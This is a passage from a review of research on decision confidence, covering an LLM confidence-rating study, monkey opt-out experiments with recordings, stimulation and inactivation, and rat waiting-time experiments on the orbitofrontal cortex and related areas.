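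Confidence ratings may already contain some of the readiness to commit that the two-stage model assigns to the action threshold. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran asked eight language models to rate their answers before offering them the chance to withhold any. The ratings predicted withholding better than they predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in area under the ROC curve. In four models, Kumaran removed what the ratings shared with confidence based on output probabilities. The remainder still predicted withholding (median area 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

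## What did the opt-out experiments in monkeys show?

Researchers can record neurons' activity before an animal acts, and they can stimulate or silence neurons to change one part of the process and observe the effect on the rest. Kiani and Shadlen recorded from neurons while two monkeys judged moving dots. On half of the trials, the monkeys could take a sure reward instead of answering. Later experiments used electric current, light and drugs to interfere with several parts of the monkey brain during similar tasks.

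### Turning down the sure target

Over 200 sessions and about 150,000 trials, both monkeys took the sure target more often when the motion was weak or brief, which was also when they made most of their errors. They also passed Shadlen and Kiani's test of whether opting out reflects confidence. They were more accurate when they turned down the sure target than when it was not offered, at almost every combination of motion strength and duration.

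In 114 of the sessions, half of the trials at each motion strength replayed the same sequence of dots. The monkeys were still more accurate on these trials when they had turned down the sure target. Since the display was identical, the monkeys must have been responding to something that varied inside their own brains.

The sure reward averaged 79% of the full reward. Kiani and Shadlen adjusted its size so that the monkeys would take the sure target on nearly half of the trials that offered it. In the two-stage model, this adjustment amounts to moving the action threshold. But they did not compare the neurons' activity at different sizes of sure reward, so the experiment did not test whether the threshold can move while confidence stays the same.

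### Neurons between two answers

Kiani and Shadlen recorded from neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) of the parietal cortex. Many LIP neurons fire when a monkey plans an eye movement to a particular region of the screen, called the neuron's response field. For 70 neurons, the researchers placed one of the two direction targets in the response field and the other on the opposite side of the screen. Each neuron fires more as evidence accumulates for the target in its response field and less as evidence accumulates for the other target, so its firing rate can be used as a measure of the decision variable.

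Firing before a monkey chose the sure target was lower than before it chose the target in the response field and higher than before it chose the opposite target. The difference was already present in the 200 milliseconds before the sure target appeared.

However, an intermediate average firing rate can arise in two ways. Suppose a neuron fires at 40 spikes per second when the monkey has settled on one direction and 20 when it has settled on the other, with a standard deviation of 8 in each case. If the neuron averages 30 before sure choices, it may have been in an intermediate state each time, with a variance of 64. Or the monkey may have settled firmly on each direction half of the time, which would give a variance of 164. Kiani and Shadlen found that the variance before sure choices was reliably smaller than such a mixture would produce.

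They also found that, on single trials, the further a neuron's firing was from its average, in either direction, the less likely the monkey was to take the sure target. This held after they subtracted the average response to each strength and direction of motion, and it also held for the repeated displays. The likelihood of a sure choice changed by less than ten percentage points across the range, but a single neuron should have little influence because many neurons contribute to a decision.

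The speed at which firing built up while the dots were moving also predicted the bet, independently of the later firing rate. Kiani and Shadlen relate this to time, since a fast build-up brings the decision variable to its bound sooner and quick decisions tend to be more reliable.

### Before the option appears

During these measurements, the monkey did not know whether it would be able to opt out. The information that predicted whether it would opt out was therefore in its brain before it was offered the choice.

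Kiani and Shadlen recorded from another 19 neurons with the sure target's location in their response fields and both direction targets outside. That location stayed the same throughout an experiment, so a monkey could have started planning an eye movement towards it as soon as the motion looked doubtful. The neurons showed no sign of such a plan, as their weak activity during the motion and the early delay did not predict whether the monkey would take the sure target. Once the sure target appeared, their first response was slightly stronger (by a median of 8%) when the monkey was going to choose it, and the difference then grew until the firing clearly indicated the coming choice.

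The 70 neurons are evidence against a sharp boundary between choice and confidence, because the same cells carried information about both. But the recordings do show a separation in time between confidence and action. The state that would determine the bet came first, and the plan to take the sure target formed only when the monkey could act on it. If the monkeys had treated the task as a contest between three options from the start, the 19 neurons should have become more active while the evidence for both directions remained weak.

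The same neurons reflected both stages, with the action appearing later. After the sure target appeared, the 70 neurons first returned to their earlier level of firing. When the monkey was going to take the sure target, their firing then drifted towards the level that normally preceded a choice of the opposite direction. Kiani and Shadlen suggest that LIP passes its information to areas that anticipate reward, and that these areas send signals back once the sure target is available. On this view, the comparison with the action threshold could take place outside LIP, but the recordings do not show where.

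If the 70 neurons had been signalling a shift of attention to where the sure target might appear, their firing should have been lower before sure choices for both directions of motion. But it was higher before sure choices when the motion was away from the response field. Expected reward is harder to rule out as an explanation because it depends on the chance of being right. Kiani and Shadlen argue against it by pointing out that stronger motion made a direction choice more likely to be rewarded, yet motion strength hardly affected firing just before the sure target appeared on trials where the monkey went on to turn it down.

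### Three parameters and a prediction

Kiani and Shadlen's model of the task has three parameters: one converts motion strength into drift, one sets the bound, and one is the action threshold, which applies to the log odds of being correct given the evidence and the time. They fitted these to how often the monkeys were right when there was no sure target and how often they chose the sure target when there was one. They then used the fitted model, without further adjustment, to predict how accurate the monkeys would be when they turned the sure target down. The predictions accounted for 95% of the variation in that accuracy across motion strengths and durations.

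The fitted threshold was a log odds of 0.59, but Kiani and Shadlen do not state the base of the logarithm. If it is a natural logarithm, the threshold corresponds to a probability of 0.64, close to the relative reward values that Khalvati and colleagues fitted to the same two monkeys. In base 10, the probability would be 0.80, almost exactly the threshold implied by the size of the sure reward. The natural logarithm is more likely because it agrees with Khalvati and colleagues' results.

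### Is it metacognition?

Kiani and Shadlen wrote that their mechanism "removes the need to resort to metacognitive explanations" of how monkeys monitor certainty. They added that an animal with a conscious feeling of certainty might base that feeling on the same signals.

A few years later, Fetsch, Kiani and Shadlen argued instead, in *Predicting the Accuracy of a Decision*, that a simple-looking mechanism is no reason to deny that the behaviour is metacognitive. A monkey that takes or refuses the sure target indicates something about its decision beyond the choice itself. In their view, explaining how it does so doesn't make the ability less real, any more than having a neural mechanism makes vision less real.

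Their model had not changed between the two papers, so the disagreement is mostly about what should be called "metacognition". Both apply an action threshold to a quantity produced by the first-order decision. The later paper also acknowledges a drawback of the task. The monkey never reports its choice and its confidence on the same trial, so when it takes the sure target, nobody finds out which direction it had picked or whether it was right.

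### Adding evidence with an electric current

Recordings can show that neurons' firing predicts a bet, but not that it influences the bet. In *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision* (2014), Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues therefore stimulated two neighbouring areas that supply the evidence, the middle temporal area (MT) and the medial superior temporal area (MST). Neurons close together in these areas tend to prefer the same direction of motion, so a weak current through an electrode can add activity in favour of one direction.

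The observer in the worked example shows what different effects of the current would look like. Suppose that the neurons near the electrode prefer rightward motion, and that declining earns 80% of the reward for a correct answer.

| Change | Declines, motion right | Declines, motion left | Correct without the option, motion right | Correct without the option, motion left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 84% | 84% |
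| 0.5 added to the evidence for "right" | 20% | 46% | 93% | 69% |
| Motion signal halved | 46% | 46% | 69% | 69% |
| Action threshold raised to 0.9 | 52% | 52% | 84% | 84% |

Extra evidence for "right" makes the observer more confident when the motion is rightward and less confident when it is leftward. Raising the threshold makes the observer opt out more often in both cases. In yes-or-no bets, a change in confidence usually can't be distinguished from a change in the threshold, but a single threshold shift can't produce an effect that reverses with the direction of motion.

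Fetsch and Kiani's team stimulated 63 sites in two monkeys, applying current on half of more than 53,000 trials. Rewards still depended on the dots, so a monkey that answered "right" to leftward motion because of the current earned nothing. The results resembled the second row of the table. With the current on, the monkeys chose the neurons' preferred direction more often. They opted out less when the dots moved in that direction and more when they moved in the opposite one. The size of the effect varied widely between sites, but sites with larger shifts in choices also tended to have larger shifts in opting out (correlation 0.87).

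The monkeys took the sure target slightly less often with the current on than with it off, even though the current produces a pattern of activity unlike anything a visual display produces and they could have opted out whenever a trial seemed odd. With the current on, they were still more accurate when they turned down the sure target than when it never appeared, so they could still judge which decisions to trust.

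Fetsch and colleagues also tested whether the monkeys were simply unwilling to choose the sure target more often. At eight sites, they raised the current tenfold, enough to activate neurons with many different preferences and blur the motion signal. The monkeys became worse at judging the direction, and their rate of sure choices rose from 45% to 49% (third row of the table). In another 42 sessions, the researchers added some motion in one direction to the display instead of using current. Choices and bets again shifted together by similar amounts.

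In the researchers' fitted model, the current acted like an extra 11 percentage points of coherent motion plus a little more noise. The extra noise explains why the monkeys opted out slightly less often, just as volatile dots made a monkey opt out less. The model used the same map from evidence to confidence and the same action threshold with and without the current. The researchers estimated the current's effects from the sure choices alone, and the model correctly predicted how the current would change direction choices. Allowing the threshold to change with the current did not improve the fit enough to justify the extra parameter.

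The current therefore changed confidence by changing the evidence, and apparently left the action threshold unchanged. This helps separate confidence from the threshold, but it is much weaker evidence about whether choice and confidence are one process. MT and MST are upstream of both, so a false signal there would affect both even if the brain computed them in different places. *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of stimulation studies, notes that testing the proposed mechanism directly would require recording from LIP while stimulating MT.

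The stimulation also led the monkeys to begin favouring the direction opposite to the neurons' preference, even on trials without current, as if to even out their answers. They then opted out most often when the motion led them to choose each direction half of the time, rather than when the dots moved equally in both directions. Their confidence seems to have reflected their own bias, much as Boundy-Singer and colleagues' reliability account would suggest. In their review, Fetsch and colleagues distinguish confidence about the world (is the motion leftward?) from confidence about whether a response is appropriate (should I choose left?). A bet can measure the first only if the animal's expectations about reward match the world.

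### Removing evidence with light

Increasing the activity of a group of neurons shows that they can influence a decision but not that the brain normally relies on them. The study reported in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* therefore reduced activity instead, in two monkeys. The researchers used a virus to make MT neurons produce a protein that reduces their firing under red light. On half of the trials, they shone a weak red light on a small cluster of neurons with similar preferences.

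Choices and bets should now have shifted away from the neurons' preferred direction, but they did so only under some conditions. The table gives the shifts in percentage points of coherent motion, with positive numbers for shifts in the expected direction.

| Trials | Shift in choices | Shift in bets |
|---|---|---|
| Firing reduced by more than 45% | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| First 500 trials of a session | 3.5 | 3.8 |
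| Later trials | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Short displays, first 500 trials | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Long displays, first 500 trials | 0.6 | −0.4 |

The light's effect on behaviour disappeared within tens of minutes, even though the light still suppressed the neurons just as strongly later in a session. The light also had little effect on behaviour when the display lasted longer than about 350 milliseconds. The most likely explanation is that later stages of processing began to rely less on the suppressed neurons. Reward is unlikely to have caused this change, since the monkeys received rewards about 4% more often with the light on.

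The effects on choices and bets faded on similar timescales. This is easier to explain if the adjustment took place in a pathway that choice and confidence share than if separate processes read the evidence in MT and each made its own adjustment. However, the effect on bets seemed to fade sooner over a session and even to reverse for a while, and the effect on choices tended to be larger when there was no sure target. None of these differences was statistically reliable, but the researchers still thought that choice and confidence might draw on the sensory evidence in partly different ways.

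Most individual sessions showed no reliable effect when taken as a whole, so this experiment is less convincing than the one with electric current. There was again no sign that the action threshold had moved. A higher or lower threshold would have changed how often the monkeys opted out for both directions of motion, but the main effect was a sideways shift.

### Silencing the pulvinar

In Komura and colleagues' experiment on the pulvinar, by contrast, monkeys opted out more often but judged the motion as well as before. In *Responses of pulvinar neurons reflect a subject's confidence in visual categorization*, they also report that the activity of some neurons there was related to the monkeys' confidence.

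Interfering with MT had changed both choices and bets, but silencing the pulvinar changed only the bets, as in the last row of the table of predictions. Opting out can therefore change without a change in the first-order decision, but it remains unclear whether confidence fell or the threshold rose.

The recordings give some reason to think that confidence itself fell, because the silenced area contained neurons that reflected it. But a neuron that is less active before an animal opts out could also be signalling how attractive the animal finds answering. Two other experiments make this second possibility plausible. *Effects of Pulvinar Inactivation on Spatial Decision-making* (2013) reports that animals with the pulvinar inactivated on one side of the brain avoided targets on the opposite side of space when the rewards on both sides were equal. A large reward on the avoided side reduced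 this bias. The study concludes that the dorsal pulvinar helps determine how desirable a movement is.

In *Dorsal pulvinar inactivation leads to spatial selection bias without perceptual deficit*, two monkeys judged colours at several levels of difficulty and answered with eye movements. Inactivating the dorsal pulvinar on one side shifted their response criterion, making them less willing to select stimuli on the affected side, but hardly changed how well they told the colours apart.

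If silencing the pulvinar makes an answer less desirable, a monkey may opt out even though it is just as confident as before. Komura and colleagues' result would then reflect a change in the second stage. However, these two experiments measured preferences between sides of space, and such a bias may not extend to a choice between answering and opting out. A separate measure of confidence, or at least a bet after every answer, would help decide between the explanations.

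### Bets about memory

Miyamoto, Osada and colleagues, in *Causal neural network of metamemory for retrospection in primates*, had two monkeys place a bet after every answer. The monkeys saw a list of four pictures, followed by a test picture. They selected the test picture to report that it had been on the list, or a "not seen" symbol to report that it had not, and then bet high or low. In a follow-up experiment described in Medical Xpress' *Cognitive neuroscience* (2018), a high bet brought a large reward after a correct answer and nothing after an error, while a low bet always brought a small reward.

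Because the monkeys answered on every trial, the researchers could measure how well the bets distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The monkeys bet high more often after correct answers. They were slower when they were wrong, but their response times did not differ reliably between high and low bets when the researchers analyzed correct answers and errors separately. The monkeys are therefore unlikely to have based their bets on hesitation, a cue that was hard to exclude in earlier animal experiments.

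In brain scans, activity differed between high and low bets in two places. One, in area 9 of the prefrontal cortex, was active for the first three pictures on the list. The other, further back in area 6, was active for the last picture. Miyamoto and colleagues then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into each place in nine sessions.

Silencing area 9 made the monkeys' bets on the earlier pictures less closely related to whether they were right. Their bets on the last picture and on new pictures did not get reliably worse. Silencing the site in area 6 impaired bets on the last picture only. Neither injection reliably changed how well the monkeys recognised the pictures, and injections of salt water had no effect on the bets.

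The main measure of betting was the phi coefficient, a correlation between being right and betting high. Moving the action threshold can change phi even when confidence stays the same. For the observer in the worked example, phi is 0.35 with a threshold of 0.8 but 0.26 with a threshold of either 0.6 or 0.95. Miyamoto and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the difference between meta-d′ and d′, which should depend less on the threshold. The impairment again depended on which site they had silenced and how old the memory was, although the statistical evidence was weaker.

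A better argument against a change in the threshold is that the impairments were selective. A monkey that had become cautious, or had stopped caring about its bets, should have bet differently on every kind of picture. With area 9 silenced, the monkey could still recognise the earlier pictures and bet sensibly on the last one, so both the first-order decision and the machinery for betting were apparently working. The impairment must lie between them, either in forming confidence about older memories or in passing that confidence on to the bet.

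This experiment gives the clearest sign in this group of a separation between choice and confidence. The result fits Fleming and Daw's second-order model, in which the evidence for confidence can get noisier while the evidence for the choice does not. It does not contradict Kiani and Shadlen's findings, since judging one's memory of a picture may require a step that judging a patch of moving dots does not. However, the numbers are small, and nine sessions per site may have been too few to detect an effect on recognition.

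Miyamoto's group found a third brain area in the follow-up experiment. According to Juntendo University (2018), activity in area 10, the frontopolar cortex, predicted how well monkeys bet on pictures they had not seen, while activity in area 9 predicted how well they bet on pictures they had seen. *Reversible Silencing of the Frontopolar Cortex Selectively Impairs Metacognitive Judgment on Non-experience* (Miyamoto, Setsuie and colleagues, 2018) reports that silencing spots in area 10 on both sides of the brain impaired only the monkeys' confidence judgments about unseen pictures.

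Fleming suggests that the frontopolar cortex keeps the mapping between private confidence and public report stable. If so, the monkeys' impairment would lie in the second stage. But an unstable mapping should also have made their bets on familiar pictures erratic, and only their bets on novel pictures were impaired. The suggestion could explain this only if the brain had a separate mapping for novelty, which the experiment cannot rule out.

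## What did the waiting-time experiments in rats show?

Unlike the monkeys that could take a sure target, rats in waiting-time tasks both make a choice and show, on the same trial, how confident they are in it by how long they wait. An experimenter who interferes with the brain can therefore check whether all the waits shift by the same amount, as they would if the action threshold had changed, or whether they no longer depend on how likely the rat is to be right.

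### From abandoned trials to measured waits

In 2008, Adam Kepecs, Zachary Mainen and colleagues recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of rats as they sorted odour mixtures into two categories. After a rat chose, but before it learned whether it was right, many of these neurons fired at rates that matched a simple calculation of confidence from the quality of the evidence.

Learned values for the mixtures could not easily explain this. A rat that had only learned how often each mixture led to a reward would expect the same chance of reward from a given mixture after a correct choice as after an error. Confidence, however, tends to be lower after an error.

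The team then lengthened the delay before the reward and let the rats abandon a trial to start a new one. In Medical Xpress (2008), Kepecs compares the rat to a driver who can't find a restaurant and has to decide whether to turn back. The rats were more willing to wait when their confidence, as estimated by the model, was higher. But staying or restarting is a yes-or-no action, so it has the same weakness as opting out.

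Lak, Kepecs, Mainen and colleagues measured how long each rat was willing to wait for a reward. Ten rats smelled mixtures of two mirror-image forms of one molecule, in ratios from 80:20 to 50:50. After choosing a port, a rat kept its snout there until it received a drop of water or gave up. The rat got no signal when it chose wrongly. Because the water ended the wait, the researchers could measure a full wait after a correct choice only on the few trials where they withheld the water.

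The researchers fitted the waiting formula in two steps. They first estimated the noise in the evidence from the rats' choices alone, which gave a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points of the mixture. With this much noise, the model sorts 95% of 80:20 mixtures correctly, 71% of 60:40 mixtures and 63% of 56:44 mixtures. They then adjusted the cost of time until the model's overall distribution of waits matched the rats'. Neither step used the relationship between a rat's waits and its accuracy, so the researchers could use that relationship to test the model.

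The rats passed the test in three ways. For mixtures of intermediate difficulty, all ten rats were more accurate on trials with long waits than short ones. Accuracy rose from about chance to nearly perfect as waiting time increased. As the mixtures became easier, the rats waited longer after correct choices and gave up sooner after errors.

Lak and colleagues conclude that only models that take the probability of being correct into account can explain these waits. The evidence supports a weaker claim, because a rat that had simply learned how long to wait at each distance from the boundary between the odours would show the same three patterns.

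Many rats also waited somewhat longer after a correct trial or a trial with a long wait, although neither effect was reliable across the group. These small shifts suggest that something other than confidence in the current choice can lengthen a rat's waits. They did not change the relationship between waiting and confidence.

### Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex

Lak and colleagues next implanted fine tubes in the brains of nine rats to inject muscimol into the orbitofrontal cortex on alternate testing days. On the days between, the rats received salt water or nothing. The researchers later examined the brains and found that the tubes had reached the intended area in only four rats, and the main results come from these four. These rats completed about 11,000 trials with the drug and 24,000 without it.

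The drug did not reliably change how accurately any of the four rats sorted the odours. The group's average waiting time also stayed the same, though it changed in one rat. But the rats waited less after correct choices and longer after errors, and their waits depended less on how difficult the mixture was. Without the drug, they sorted odours much more accurately on trials with long waits than on trials with short ones, a difference that almost disappeared with the drug.

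A changed action threshold would shift all waits by the same amount, which does not match this result. A threshold that varied at random from trial to trial would not explain it either. Individual waits would vary more, but the average waits for easy and difficult trials would stay as far apart as before, as long as few waits reached zero.

The results look more like those of the earlier agent that takes its confidence from a random trial half the time. Lak and colleagues also found that the drug reduced a rescaled version of the area under the type 2 ROC curve, computed from waiting times instead of ratings, in all four rats. The earlier waiting example, with two trials at confidences of 0.65 and 0.95, illustrates how much different changes would matter. With realistic errors in judging time, the agent waits longer on the more confident trial 97% of the time. Halving either the cost of time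 or the log odds of confidence lowers this to 93%, while taking confidence from a random trial half the time lowers it to 74%.

Several simpler explanations do not fit the results. If the drug had made the rats lose interest in the reward, they should have waited less after errors too, but they waited longer. If it had made them lose track of time, their average wait should have changed, or their waits should at least have become more variable without such a selective change. The five rats with misplaced tubes provide another check. In three of them, the tubes lay too far to the side, and the drug affected neither accuracy nor waiting. In the other two, the drug probably also reached the piriform cortex, which processes smells, and these rats became worse at sorting the odours.

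Choice and waiting therefore depend on the orbitofrontal cortex to different degrees, but at least three accounts of what the drug disrupted fit the results:

- The orbitofrontal cortex computes confidence, so silencing it removes the estimate.
- Another area computes confidence, and the orbitofrontal cortex holds it while the rat waits.
- Confidence stays intact elsewhere, and the orbitofrontal cortex passes it to whatever decides when to leave.

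Lak and colleagues favour an account in which the areas that make the perceptual decision compute choice and confidence together, then relay confidence to the orbitofrontal cortex. On this account, a rat whose orbitofrontal cortex is silenced might still have good confidence but be unable to use it to decide how long to wait. Medical Xpress (2014) reports that rats need the area to "express" confidence, which is consistent with all three accounts.

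Muscimol acts for a whole session, so its timing can't show whether the area computes confidence or holds it during the wait. Silencing the area only during the choice, or only after the rat had started to wait, would help to separate the two. To find out whether confidence survived the silencing, researchers would need to measure a second behaviour that depends on confidence but does not involve waiting.

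### One signal for two behaviours

A reward can bias a rat's next choice, most strongly when the rewarded decision was difficult. *Reinforcement biases subsequent perceptual decisions when confidence is low* reports that this bias carries over from one sense to another. In an experiment that mixed odour and sound trials, rats changed their odour choices after difficult sound decisions, and vice versa.

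Masset, Ott and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, looked for neurons that could support both this updating and waiting. They found single neurons that represented the rat's confidence whether it had chosen by smell or by sound. Their activity predicted how long the rat would wait on the current trial and how it would adjust its choice strategy from one trial to the next.

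A neuron that predicts only waiting might represent the planned length of the wait, which belongs to the action stage, rather than confidence. Masset and colleagues studied two behaviours that depend on confidence in different ways. A rat should wait longer when its confidence is high, but a reward should change its next choice more when its confidence is low. A signal that predicts both behaviours is easier to explain as an estimate of confidence that different actions can use, each with its own rule. Because the signal generalises across smell and sound, the neurons are also unlikely to represent some feature of the odours.

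However, expected reward would be just as general, because if every correct choice earns the same amount of water, expected reward is confidence multiplied by that amount. The recordings also show only that the neurons predict both behaviours, not that both behaviours depend on them. If silencing the orbitofrontal cortex disrupted waiting but left confidence-dependent updating intact, the confidence estimate would have to be available outside that region.

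A rat's waiting time might also reflect the value it has learned for a particular stimulus, rather than its confidence. Testing rats on new stimuli can help to address this problem. In *Rats employ a task general strategy to report calibrated confidence during learning*, Christensen, Ott and colleagues (2022) tested rats that were still learning which response went with which stimulus. They concluded that the rats' confidence reports were calibrated during learning, before the animals could have had long experience of what each stimulus was worth.

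### Two regions with different effects

If the two stages depend on different brain areas, silencing one area should flatten the relationship between confidence and waiting time, and silencing another should make all waits longer or shorter. Stolyarova, Rakhshan and colleagues (2019) came close to finding both effects in *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence*.

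The rats looked at a patch of stripes hidden in visual noise and touched the left or right side of a screen to report whether the stripes were horizontal or vertical. The researchers varied both the contrast of the whole image and the strength of the stripes relative to the noise. Correct choices earned a sugar pellet 70% of the time, after a random delay averaging 8 seconds. A rat could give up waiting and start a new trial at any time from 2 seconds after its choice.

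The researchers used a virus to make neurons produce an artificial receptor, then reduced those neurons' activity with a drug that acts on the receptor. Seven rats had the receptor in the anterior cingulate cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain, and eight had it in the basolateral amygdala, a deeper region involved in learning about rewards. Another 16 rats received a virus without the receptor, and the drug did not have the same effects on them.

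| | Change in average wait | Extra wait for each step in signal strength | Metacognitive efficiency (meta-d′/d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control sessions | – | 1.9 s | – |
| Amygdala silenced | 4.6 s shorter | 1.6 s | No reliable change |
| Anterior cingulate silenced | 3.5 s longer | None (−0.3 s, not reliable) | Fell by 0.24 |

Neither treatment reliably affected how well the rats judged the stripes. With the amygdala silenced, the rats gave up sooner but still waited longer after clearer stimuli, and their waiting times separated correct choices from errors as well as before. This is close to the uniform shift that the waiting formula predicts for a higher threshold. With a mean delay of 8 seconds, raising the threshold from 0.30 to 0.43 would shorten every wait by about 4.6 seconds.

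A uniform loss of confidence on the log-odds scale would have the same effect. Stolyarova and colleagues favour impulsiveness as the explanation, citing earlier work in which damage to this part of the amygdala made animals less tolerant of delay. Impulsiveness would be a change in the second stage, but the waiting times alone are not enough to tell which stage changed.

In another part of the experiment, Stolyarova and colleagues reversed the rule, so that stripes that had meant "left" now meant "right". Each rat relearned the task with a stimulus that had previously led to either long waits (high confidence) or short waits (low confidence). The two groups had been equally accurate before the reversal, but the rats with the high-confidence stimulus learned the new rule faster. Silencing either brain area removed this advantage, and silencing the amygdala also reversed the effect of confidence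 on how the rats responded to rewards and failures. These effects on learning would not be expected if the amygdala only helped to set a threshold for waiting.

The anterior cingulate result is also a mixed case. The agent that sometimes takes its confidence from a random trial has the same average wait as before, but these rats waited longer on average. Stolyarova and colleagues argue that the rats had not simply become more patient, because the increase was uneven and waits for the highest-contrast stimuli fell below the control level. They suggest that the rats used something like an average wait in place of the visual evidence. If that was their old average, it would explain the flat slope but not the longer waits.

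What the waits measured is also less clear in this task. As the stripes became clearer, the rats waited longer after errors as well as after correct choices, unlike the rats in the odour task. They may have treated visibility as a reason for confidence, as people sometimes seem to do. If so, losing sensitivity to visibility would make their waits vary less with it. But metacognitive efficiency fell too, so the rats had also become worse at telling their correct choices from their errors.

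### Neurons that fire when a rat gives up

In a two-stage account of waiting, some mechanism must end the wait when confidence has fallen far enough. Ott (2021) describes a candidate for this mechanism in *Orbitofrontalkortex-Netzwerke verantwortlich für Entscheidungssicherheit* ("Orbitofrontal cortex networks responsible for decision confidence"), a research project report.

Ott recorded from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of rats doing a waiting-time task. Many neurons encoded confidence immediately after the choice. Others changed their activity gradually during the wait, and this change predicted how long the rat would stay. Another group increased its firing sharply just before the rat left. This sequence matches the order of events in the two-stage model, with a confidence estimate first, then a quantity that develops over the wait, and finally a signal shortly before the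 action.

Ott also identified one type of cell, inhibitory neurons that contain the protein parvalbumin and mostly quiet their neighbours. In genetically modified rats, these neurons respond to light, so a flash can pick them out among the recorded cells. Many of them became active just when the rats gave up waiting. They could help compare confidence with the threshold, or they could help end the waiting once another area has made that comparison.

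These neurons could also accompany the decision to leave without causing it. Ott found that they carried information about the trial's outcome too, and activity so close to a movement might be part of preparing for it. The second-stage account could be tested by activating the neurons slightly. If the account is right, rats should leave earlier at every level of confidence, without changing their choices or flattening the relationship between confidence and waiting.

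Signals related to giving up also appear in other parts of the brain. *The Role of Serotonin in the Regulation of Patience and Impulsivity* describes serotonin-releasing neurons that stay active while a rat waits for a delayed reward. When the delay became too long, their activity stopped before the rat gave up. These rats had not made a difficult perceptual decision, so the signal can't be specific to doubt about a choice. A rat may give up for many reasons, so a mechanism for deciding when to leave need not depend on doubt.

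Anderson, Lambourne and colleagues (2024), in *Anatomical and functional dissection of orbitofrontal cortex neurons' contributions to decision confidence*, identified orbitofrontal neurons by the deeper brain areas they send output to, and report that different types make distinct contributions. If one output pathway carried confidence to the decision about how long to wait and another carried it to learning, silencing each pathway separately would test whether both use the same confidence estimate.

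### Does the use of confidence change its representation?

In most of these experiments, confidence was useful to the rats because it helped them decide how long to wait. A 2025 preprint, *Behavioral expression of decision confidence engages disentangled confidence coding*, compares this with a situation where confidence is less useful. It describes recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex of rats doing two versions of a perceptual task that differed only in how uncertain the timing of the reward was. It reports that engagement in the task aligned the neural population's activity along a dimension that represented confidence, and that this alignment allowed the rats to use their confidence.

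This complicates a strict separation between confidence and action in the brain. The task change altered what the rat could do with its confidence, and it also affected how the orbitofrontal cortex represented confidence. The confidence estimate may have been the same in both versions of the task, but in a form that other brain areas could read more easily when the rat needed it. The recordings can't show that the change in representation caused the rats to use their confidence.

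Single neurons seem more stable. In *Persistence of neural tuning dynamics in rat orbitofrontal cortex* (2024), rats judged streams of clicks in two tasks, one with changing reward sizes and one in which they had to wait for rewards. Neurons related to confidence, waiting or the outcome mostly stayed in the same category in both tasks, though some changed when the information they carried was no longer relevant.

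The medial prefrontal cortex may combine confidence with the other quantities that affect waiting. A 2026 conference poster, *Single neurons in rat medial prefrontal cortex encode decision variables*, reports that some neurons there encoded confidence, some encoded reward size, and some encoded the combined value of both. The activity of other neurons ramped up or down during the wait and predicted its length. To decide how long to wait, a rat would need to compare the combined value of confidence and reward size with what it could gain by using the time differently.

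### What else makes a rat wait?

Rats wait even when they have made no perceptual decision. *Behavioural Correlate of Choice Confidence in a Discrete Trial Paradigm* (2011) reports that they stayed longer at a spout that had delivered rewards more often. *Temporal dynamics of choice behavior in rats and humans* (2016) extends this finding to people, who spent more time pressing a key after choosing the option with the higher chance of reward. Both results show that waiting time increases with the expectation of reward. It measures confidence only if nothing else that affects this expectation varies between the trials being compared.

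Mice also adjust their timing to the reliability of a cue. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to context-dependent timing under ambiguity*, Marmur, Rajabi and colleagues (2026) had mice listen for a change in a sound. The cues stayed the same, but how reliably they predicted reward varied between blocks of trials. The mice responded later when the cues were less reliable. Inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex weakened this adjustment and made the mice respond more often as if they were ignoring the cues. Because these mice waited before responding, rather than after making a choice, the orbitofrontal cortex may have a role in timing that goes beyond reporting confidence in a finished choice.

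The best waiting time also depends on how long the animal spends travelling. In *A cognitive process model captures near-optimal confidence-guided waiting in rats*, Boyd-Meredith, Piet and colleagues (2024) derived the best waiting times with travel time as an explicit term. If an agent earns 0.8 rewards per trial and each trial takes 4 seconds, it earns 0.2 rewards per second. An extra second of travel on every trial would reduce that rate to 0.16. With a mean delay of 1.5 seconds, the threshold would fall from 0.30 to 0.24, and every wait would grow by about 0.46 seconds. A rat that walked more slowly should therefore wait longer even if its confidence had not changed.

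Patience can be hard to distinguish from optimism, even though it seems to be a clear second-stage influence. Stimulating serotonin-releasing fibres in the orbitofrontal cortex promotes waiting, according to *Serotonergic projections to the orbitofrontal and medial prefrontal cortices differentially modulate waiting* (2020). The paper's model of this effect treats serotonin as signalling how likely a reward was from the start. In the waiting formula, raising that probability has the same effect as lowering the threshold.

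Some of the variation in waiting may begin before the rat has any evidence. *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* discusses an experiment in which rats could take a small reward at once or wait for a larger one. The activity of some motor cortex neurons predicted how long a rat would wait, and most of these predictive periods fell around the start of the trial or earlier. In a confidence experiment, such influences would make single waits less informative, but averaging over many trials should remove them if they are unrelated to the stimulus.

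A rat might also keep waiting because it has already waited, just as people are said to persist with something because of sunk costs. In *Sunk costs account for rats' decisions on an intertemporal foraging task*, Wikenheiser and Redish (2012) studied rats on a circular track with three feeders, each with its own fixed delay, and concluded that past investment helped explain whether the rats stayed or left. If past investment had the same effect in a waiting-time task, long waits would become even longer, and equal changes in confidence would no longer produce equal changes in waiting time.

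Ott, Masset and colleagues (2022), in *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents*, argue that the evidence for sunk costs in such tasks can result from a statistical illusion. For example, the agent described earlier is willing to wait 2.2 seconds on half of its trials and 5.7 seconds on the other half, when it is more confident. At the start of an unrewarded wait, it has a 50% chance of staying for at least another 2.5 seconds. Three seconds later, that chance is 100%, because only the high-confidence trials remain. This makes it look as if the time already spent waiting has made the agent more committed. Other researchers dispute that this explains all of the evidence.

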